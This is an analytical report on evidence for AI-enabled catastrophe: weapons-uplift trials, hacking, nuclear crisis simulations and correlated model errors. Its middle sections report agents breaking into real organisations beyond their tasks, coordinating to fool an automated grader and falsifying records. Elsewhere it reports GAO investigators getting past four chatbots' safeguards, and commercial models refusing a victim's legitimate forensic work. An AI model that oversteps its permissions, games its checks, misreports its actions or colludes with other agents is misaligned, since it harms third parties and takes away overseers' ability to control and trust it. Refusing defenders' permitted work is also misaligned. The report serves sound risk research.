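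The Hugging Face hack further blurs the line between present harms and catastrophic risks, since it had an identifiable victim and was also the kind of event that people worried about catastrophe had warned of. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose title refers to people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, doubts that the agents acted of their own volition, but says software doesn't need to be autonomous to do terrible damage. Disclosure of serious incidents, outside audits and liability for the damage would be useful whether or not the agents acted of their own volition.

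## Evidence on whether AI makes mass-casualty attacks easier

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption offers no protection against attackers, so the risk from attackers depends largely on how much AI adds to what they could already do. Researchers call this addition uplift, meaning how much AI help raises a person's chance of completing a task. The internet already offers a lot of help, so a chatbot's correct answer about a virus gives no uplift if a search engine would have led to the same answer just as quickly.

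To study whether AI makes mass-casualty attacks easier, researchers set harmless tasks that resemble parts of an attack, or ask experts to grade plans that nobody will carry out. Letting people attempt a real attack would be unethical.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct evidence on biological weapons comes from a trial at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models ran without their usual safety filters. Nobody taught the participants the procedures or told them which materials to use,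 and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Participants tried to make a kind of virus not known to cause disease.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2% of that group), compared with five people without AI (6.6%).

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. Only nine people across both groups finished the sequence, and three more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, with a success rate of 9.1%. Hong and colleagues had chosen the size of the trial expecting about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

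Most of the other measures slightly favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI may therefore have cut the success rate by a quarter or more than doubled it, though some benefit was more likely than none.

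The participants had trouble getting good help. For the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and beginners could not easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because videos show what to do with one's hands. Two fifths of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work.

The trial is weak evidence about the models available now. Participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 came out only two weeks before the trial ended. Models have improved a great deal since then, and users may have become better at getting help from them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But participants were spared some of the work a real attacker would face, since they had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine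 the tasks into one project.

### Larger gains on a screen

Novices did far better with the same generation of models on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets that the experts had attempted.

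The two studies used largely the same models, so better models can't explain the gap between their results. The more likely explanation is that a model can give a beginner the answer to a written question but can't keep the beginner's cells alive in the lab. The on-screen study was also weakened by its small size and by participants knowing which group they were in.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. In those cases the person held the model back, so an AI agent that did more of the work itself might do better. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three digital tasks, including one on whether a design could get past the screening of DNA orders. Every agent outperformed the median expert on all three. One model also wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly.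 If robots take over more of the handwork, the difficulties that defeated most people in the Cambridge laboratory will matter less.

Trials that test only novices may also miss the people AI helps most. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

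A third study, led by Amazon researchers, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people with limited scientific training wrote plans to harm at least 100 people or, in the nuclear case, to smuggle nuclear material. Some planned with the internet, some with a model that Amazon had not yet released, and some began without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

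| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% without AI |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Written attack plans | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |

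The experts often rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's, but this instruction did not reliably lead to a better plan. In biology, 19% of the AI-assisted plans received that rating, yet the plans were not materially better than those of people with a search engine. A company that tested only its model's knowledge would have overestimated the biological danger. After the radiological result, the developers retrained the model and changed its filters, and they report that it then stayed below their thresholds. These results concern only written plans, and the experts could only guess whether a plan would have worked.

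### Company thresholds and expert forecasts

Several developers have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a specified level of danger. Their decisions in 2026 were more worrying than the laboratory trial. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest public model, would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

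These decisions are compatible with the trial's results, partly because the two concern different people. A state weapons programme already has trained staff who can recognise a wrong answer, whereas most of Hong's undergraduates could not. "Cannot rule out" is also a weaker claim than "has shown". A company may be unable to rule out a danger because its model is very capable or because its tests are too crude. Acting on that doubt is reasonable, but outsiders can't infer from it how large the uplift is.

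The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. If the annual risk stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower estimate and 14% at the higher one.

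One of those abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which a leading model outscored 94% of individual virologists on such a test, so models are no longer far from meeting that condition. But the laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that high scores on such a test would raise the risk fivefold.

The experts also thought that safeguards could undo most of the increase in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, they considered a scenario in which AI enabled 10% or even 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza. They forecast that the risk would fall back close to its baseline if frontier models were kept closed and hard to misuse and DNA suppliers were also required to screen their customers and orders.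 Governments could still require the screening, but keeping capable models closed would be harder because open-weight models follow closely behind closed ones.

### Hacking

AI has changed hacking more clearly than biology, because a model can carry out most of a cyberattack itself. Stephen Casper, the computer scientist who described the Belfer Center's paper to the Harvard Gazette, thinks recent events have shown that models such as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are better than people at persistent attacks and at finding software flaws. He thinks swarms of agents running on models not much more powerful than these might be able to carry out large attacks on important infrastructure.

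The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also reported in May 2026 that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend on its hacking tasks. On 1 September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework, and said that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full hacking abilities.

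A test network can show whether a model can break in and move from one machine to the next. It tells us less about how the model would do against a company whose staff notice odd traffic and start disconnecting machines. It also can't show whether anyone would die. As with a shared failure, deaths would depend largely on how long essential services stayed down.

Defenders have the same tools. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, the company's response team used AI agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker and identify the stolen credentials. The team first tried commercial models, which refused, apparently because the real attack commands looked like a request for help with an attack, so safeguards meant for attackers slowed the victim down. The team finished the job with GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own machines,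 outside the commercial providers' control. But the agents helped only after the damage was done, and defenders would gain more from finding and fixing the flaw before an attack.

### Nuclear crises

AI would probably contribute to a nuclear catastrophe through governments rather than terrorists, who would first need to obtain nuclear material. According to Global Challenges Foundation (2025), AI could cause more false alarms in early-warning systems, open command systems to cyberattack, or make a government doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike. A government that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to use them early. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a collection of research on AI's possible role in decisions to go to war.

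Evidence on how language models would behave in military and diplomatic decisions comes mainly from simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models run imaginary countries that could negotiate, arm themselves or attack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now old, so their escalation rates are weak evidence about current ones.

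Even with newer models, the main difficulty would remain that a model in a simulation faces no real consequences and may respond as if it were writing a story about a war. In a real crisis, officers and ministers would decide whether to follow its advice. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. A simulation without such a person can't show how often someone would overrule the model, or whether officers who had relied on AI for years would still be willing to.

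Simulations are more useful for finding faults in a model than for predicting war, since no number of simulated wars gives the probability of a real one. A defence ministry would learn something important if a model recommended patience in one version of a crisis and a strike in another that differed only in wording. Repeated tests could also show whether several countries' AI advisers would make the same mistake because they relied on similar models.

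### What attackers have done so far

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators asked two of the chatbots for help with a mass-casualty bombing and the other two for help with an attack on the electricity grid. All four refused some requests, but the investigators got past each chatbot's safeguards in under 12 hours and judged the resulting plans largely viable.

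The GAO test is better evidence about safeguards than about uplift, because the investigators added outside sources and their own experience and did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary web search. According to International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), the answers included inaccurate maps and an attack date on which the target event wasn't taking place. OpenAI later put many of the same requests to GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals, though nobody outside the company has checked this. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

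Some terrorists already use AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to operate captured weapons, study failed attacks and plan new tactics. The interviewer notes that these attacks have not reached the scale of a mass-casualty catastrophe. The interviews can't show how many of the deaths were due to AI, because Boko Haram was killing large numbers of people long before it started using AI.

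This pattern fits terrorists' known preference for familiar weapons. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* reports that guns and several kinds of bomb account for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. A group loses money, time and reputation if a new weapon fails, whereas a gun usually works. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, an analysis reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, finds little evidence that AI has greatly increased terrorists' operational ability. These findings are reassuring about the typical group, but less so about the rare group that wants to cause a pandemic, because it can't do that with guns or bombs.

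The anthrax letters of 2001 contained jihadist slogans, but the FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a US government biological weapons researcher with access to secure laboratories (CTC Sentinel, 2026). Someone like Ivins would need little help from AI. The worry about uplift is that AI could one day enable people without his training to carry out a similar or worse attack.

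### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out how it came about. The Belfer Center's paper applies this method to an AI-enabled terrorist attack above the threshold taken from frontier AI laws. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the main concerns are biological, chemical and cyber attacks. He was more confident about cyber, because there is less open research on biology and chemistry and there has been no major incident so far. He did mention a case in India where people had consulted AI models about poisons such as ricin. He saw credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", but said it was hard to be precise.

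The paper claims that such an attack would probably involve an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious accounts. Casper thinks these measures work very well together. The user of an open-weight model controls the computer it runs on, so nobody else monitors how it is used. Removing the model's refusals costs at most a few thousand dollars, and Casper says that about 15,000 uncensored models are publicly available on Hugging Face. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the defences for open-weight models as less well studied.

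The evidence so far only partly supports this claim. The former Boko Haram members described using leading systems, and the GAO got its plans from four of the best-known commercial chatbots. About 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study who used AI or the internet reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards. Casper could answer that these companies guard against biological weapons more strictly than against bombs, or that some of the systems were poorly safeguarded. The second answer would make the claim hard to test, because any closed model that contributed to an attack would then count as poorly safeguarded.

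For the first six months or so after a new capability appears, only closed models have it, so an early attack would have to use one of them. Open-weight models become the easier route once they catch up, and Casper expected one to match the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that because an open-weight release has no gatekeeping and reaches every kind of user at once, developers may need to set a lower limit on the capabilities of open-weight models than on those of closed ones. A lower limit would also take capable open-weight models away from defenders, such as the team at Hugging Face.

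### From a test result to a catastrophe

Most of this evidence concerns single steps or events far smaller than a global catastrophe. Amazon's scenarios had a target of 100 casualties, and the Belfer Center's threshold is 50. Even the epidemic in the forecasts would kill only 100,000 people, a tenth of the million in the Delphi study's top category.

How much AI adds to the danger depends on how its help is spread over the steps of an attack. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so the whole plan works about 3% of the time. If AI raises one step to 90%, the plan works 5.6% of the time. If it raises all five to 70%, the plan works nearly 17% of the time. Modest help at every step can therefore add more danger than excellent help at one. This makes the small lead of Hong's AI group at almost every step more interesting than the fact that it didn't finish more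 often, although the steps in the trial covered only part of what an attack would require.

Heavy use of AI could also increase the number of attempted attacks. People who had AI in the laboratory trial were more likely to start the tasks. If the same is true of would-be attackers, there could be more attacks even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed.

A better trial would use current models and agents, include people with some training in biology, and have them carry a harmless project through from ordering materials to the final product. It would also need about four times as many people as Hong and colleagues had. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a standard calculation suggests that each group would need roughly 300 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The models might be out of date again by the time the results appeared.

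A record of real plots would show whether AI helps people who are actually planning attacks, which a trial can't show. For each plot, including those that failed, investigators could note whether the plotters used AI, which model they used, what output it gave, and where the plan broke down. Companies hold much of this information in their chat logs, and police hold most of the rest. If plots with AI began to get further than similar plots without it, that would be much stronger evidence of AI's effect than any test score.

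## Evidence on whether AI agents stay within their limits

The other route to a sudden catastrophe is a loss of control, which depends partly on whether agents go beyond what their operators allow. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute all reported that agents under test had acted against real companies or people without permission.

Most of these cases come from hacking tests, in which a developer asks a model to break into a practice target to find out how dangerous the model could be. The cases are hard to interpret because the testers had asked for an attack of some kind.

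### The attack on Hugging Face

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit a particular software flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated the agents' behaviour with help from a Redwood Research researcher. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

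Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as specified. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed with one another. About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

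The agents worked out within hours how to produce the answers they needed. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that an automated grader would check how they had obtained each answer and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the grader. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the grader worked, whereas OpenAI reported that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat, so they could have passed by just submitting their answers.

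On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers and shared it. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours joined the attack, though only a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched ever found the board. In the reasoning they wrote before acting, the agents that joined acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They apparently joined because they expected the results to help the group.

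The attackers ran their own code in 41 worker processes on Hugging Face's live service, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. They also misused accounts or machines belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July, nine days after it began, while investigating an alarm about something else. Agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure on 19 July.

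OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, agents in training started leaving one another notes and reached the internet, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June, another alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering the damage.

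METR's counts are more reliable than its explanation of why the agents acted as they did. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read in full. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material, although some of the attackers ran on the same model, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The falsifications METR found were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning that it saw was about fooling the automated grader rather than people.

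OpenAI blocked further ExploitGym runs on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests on 23 July while it looked for similar cases. These pauses were fairly easy to make because few people used the research model and no hospital or payment network relied on it.

### Other incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and then got further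 into that company's infrastructure. An unreleased model broke into a third company but stopped when it worked out that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had said they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It then reran Mythos 5 from several points in the incident, with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards finishing the task, and concedes that it relied too much on what the models said they believed.

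The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which it had deliberately given internet access. In ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, and in one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI's monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm.

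Two later cases are less well documented. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while conducting research, which came to light in September. If the agent was doing ordinary work for a user, this case would be better evidence about everyday risk than another hacking test.

The other case happened in October. According to AndreyEx's Russian-language report *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, about 40 agents run by the research company Trajectory Labs probed the live website of Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, for administrators' login details and confidential test records. Epoch detected the activity itself. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch could not confirm this. The experimenters had given the agents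 a task with no solution and told them never to give up.

### How rare acts add up

Suppose an agent commits one serious unauthorised act, such as breaking into a company, in every million tasks. If the chance of such an act per task is p and people give agents N tasks, the expected number of serious acts is p × N. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Tasks per day | Serious acts expected at one per million tasks |
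|---|---|
| 10 (one busy user) | one in 274 years |
| 10,000 (a large company) | one in 100 days |
| 1 million | one a day |
| 1 billion | 1,000 a day |

With a million tasks a day, there is a 63% chance of at least one serious act on any given day, and one is almost certain within a week. Even so, very few users would have had an agent do anything of the kind.

Ordinary testing would miss a risk this small. A developer who runs 1,000 tests without an incident can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three per thousand. At a million tasks a day, that could still mean up to about 3,000 serious acts a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without an incident.

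Incidents may also come in clusters, as they did when one agent's discovery drew hundreds of others into the attack on Hugging Face. An average of one serious act a day could mean one agent misbehaving each day, or 700 agents joining a single attack about every two years. The single attack could do far more damage, and people would have much less warning of it.

### Why test rates don't carry over to ordinary use

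AISI's rate of about 8% (ten runs in 122) can't be applied to the tasks people give agents at work. The testers had asked for hacking and had switched off the filters that normally block it. Some of the tasks were impossible, or the instructions made them look that way. The ten runs weren't independent either, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents reused.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its research models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software it gives to customers. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that figure. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when models run many tasks. If the original rate were 1%, there would still be 100 incidents per million similar tasks.

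The rate also depends on what one counts as an opportunity, so a company could truthfully publish any of three figures. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or one in 23,500. Its wider search covered about 481 million transcripts and found only the seven bad runs already known, or one in 69 million. But most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Among the 9.2 million that the first stage of the search flagged, the rate was about one in 1.3 million.

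Ordinary use is in some ways more dangerous than a test, because customers give agents real passwords and permissions, and most have no security team reading the logs. The behaviour also occurs outside hacking tasks. In May, an OpenAI agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open, and it tried to break into an internal service to get them. Many office tasks are impossible for a similar reason, because somebody forgot to share a file. The security executive Zack Korman told ITPro that the risk rises dramatically when someone gives an agent a long, difficult task and leaves it unsupervised. Similarly, OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work on a task.

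### Early loss of control, or badly run tests

The attack on Hugging Face looks like an early loss of control in several ways. Hundreds of agents acted for days without OpenAI's knowledge, divided up the work and tried to falsify records. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded agents for working around obstacles in unintended ways, and that this behaviour became more common during training. The problem was therefore partly a learned tendency, which another badly designed task might trigger again.

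On the other hand, OpenAI regained control without much difficulty. It shut down the agents and rebuilt the affected systems, and nobody has reported that the agents resisted. The agents were also still trying to pass their test. In its own cases, Anthropic found no sign that agents had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide from human overseers. The classic argument for a catastrophe concerns systems that gather power and avoid shutdown, and these incidents are only weak evidence that current agents would do either on a large scale.

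Later evidence weakens some of the reassuring accounts. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune also suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating. But in transcripts described in METR's August report, agents discussed at length how to cheat without the grader catching them. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's report, because AISI is a government body with no model to sell and was disclosing a failure in its own testing.

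Human intervention only partly explains how the incidents were contained. Most of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including the main coordinators, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Anthropic's incidents ended on their own, and it discovered the earliest one about seven months later. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The damage was probably small in part because the agents didn't need to cause more to get a passing grade. Agents with the same abilities and a more destructive task might have caused much more.

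### Evidence that would decide between the two readings

The most useful evidence would be the number of serious unauthorised acts per million tasks, reported by every large developer under the same definition. Developers would need to separate tests from ordinary use, list which safeguards were on, and count only tasks in which the agent had the means to do harm. If the incidents came mainly from badly configured tests, the rate in ordinary use should be very low and stay low as agents take on longer jobs. If agents instead generally tend to overstep when something blocks them, incidents should keep appearing in well-run systems, including on tasks unrelated to hacking.

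Current disclosures are not enough to determine whether AI agents stay within their limits. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a security company's list of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median delay before disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the reports fully explained the cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. The list also can't be used to calculate an incident rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out in that time or how many incidents went unnoticed or unreported.

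Experiments can help assess severity. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR's inquiry at OpenAI covered neither question. Its agreement with Anthropic is broader, running for an initial eight weeks and giving METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

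Anthropic has recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The improvement is encouraging, but the newer models attacked only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A better test would measure how often agents stop when they have clear evidence that the target is real and the attack is unauthorised.

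## Evidence on whether AI failures coincide and spread

The agents that attacked Hugging Face failed together, but nearly all ran on one model and were working on the same kind of task in the same company's test. It is harder to tell whether separate institutions would fail together, especially if they bought different models. Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes, and financial regulators have studied what might happen if they did. But the best records of large shared failures still come from ordinary software.

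### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. It excluded questions that either model got right because good models agree on most questions by both being right. In one set of 14,042 questions, each had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time on average. On a harder set, where most questions had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

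Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. Two models of average accuracy from different companies would share a wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to the paper's regression for the first set. The estimate rises to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Their measure builds on a simpler one:

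κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement. Goel and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers, and found that the graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them. A bank that checks one model's work with another may therefore have a weaker check than it thinks.

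More similar mistakes don't necessarily mean more joint failures. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean no relationship. Five smaller open-weight models were right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20. If two models each err with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both err is

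p² + ρp(1 − p).

This gives a joint failure rate of 16% for a pair of the smaller models and just under 5% for a pair of the frontier models. The frontier pair's rate is lower because each model fails less often. If their errors were independent, they would fail together only 0.6% of the time, so assuming independence would underestimate that rate more than sevenfold. By a standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the three frontier models provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models.

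Kim's group also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which 20 firms each interviewed a quarter of the applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. This shows that an applicant turned down by one firm can't count on an independent judgement from the next. The 20% doesn't measure unjust rejections, because some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job.

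### Shared flaws or hard questions

AI models can make the same mistakes because some questions are hard for all of them and some wrong answers seem plausible. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

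*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) analysed the kind of leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used, but adjusted for the difficulty of each question. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a flaw shared by every model would just make the affected questions look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, these seemed hardly correlated, and the correlation appeared only as they added other companies' models. They could not tell whether the models were independent or too alike for the method to detect their correlation.

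Hossain and colleagues tried another way to account for question difficulty, estimating it from the weaker models' mistakes. With this adjustment, the correlation between frontier models barely changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. This is some evidence for shared flaws, though different questions may be hard for weak and strong models.

If AI systems at a hundred clinics miss the same new disease, patients suffer whatever the cause, but the best response depends on the cause. A second opinion from a person or a differently built system could save lives if the models share a flaw. If the disease is just hard to recognise, doctors working alone would probably have missed it too, and AI has added little to the danger.

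Pairwise correlations can also understate the risk of the worst case, in which every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics questions to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the questions, while a statistical model fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 questions, and a faulty answer key would also make every model look wrong. On multiple-choice science questions, the models never all failed on the same question, but when Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model got the same ten wrong. Most real work has no list of options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often every model is wrong.

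The estimates also vary widely from test to test. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the error patterns of eight models had an average correlation of 0.90, but those of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which used only 41 questions, the correlation across six AI companies fell from 0.43 to 0.21 when the scoring changed. Using different models usually lowers the correlation somewhat. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that repeated estimates by the same small model had error correlations of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for estimates by different models.

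Evidence that models write alike is weaker. An earlier paper described language models as an "Artificial Hivemind", partly because their metaphors about time were similar. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 models, and about 80% of the responses compared time to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The original paper also judged similarity against answers to unrelated prompts, which makes almost any two answers to the same prompt look alike. Some excess similarity remained against a fairer baseline. Neither paper collected human answers for comparison. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared models with people in simple games and found that models' choices were much more alike than people's, even when the models had no reason to agree.

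### Whether the mistakes spread to people

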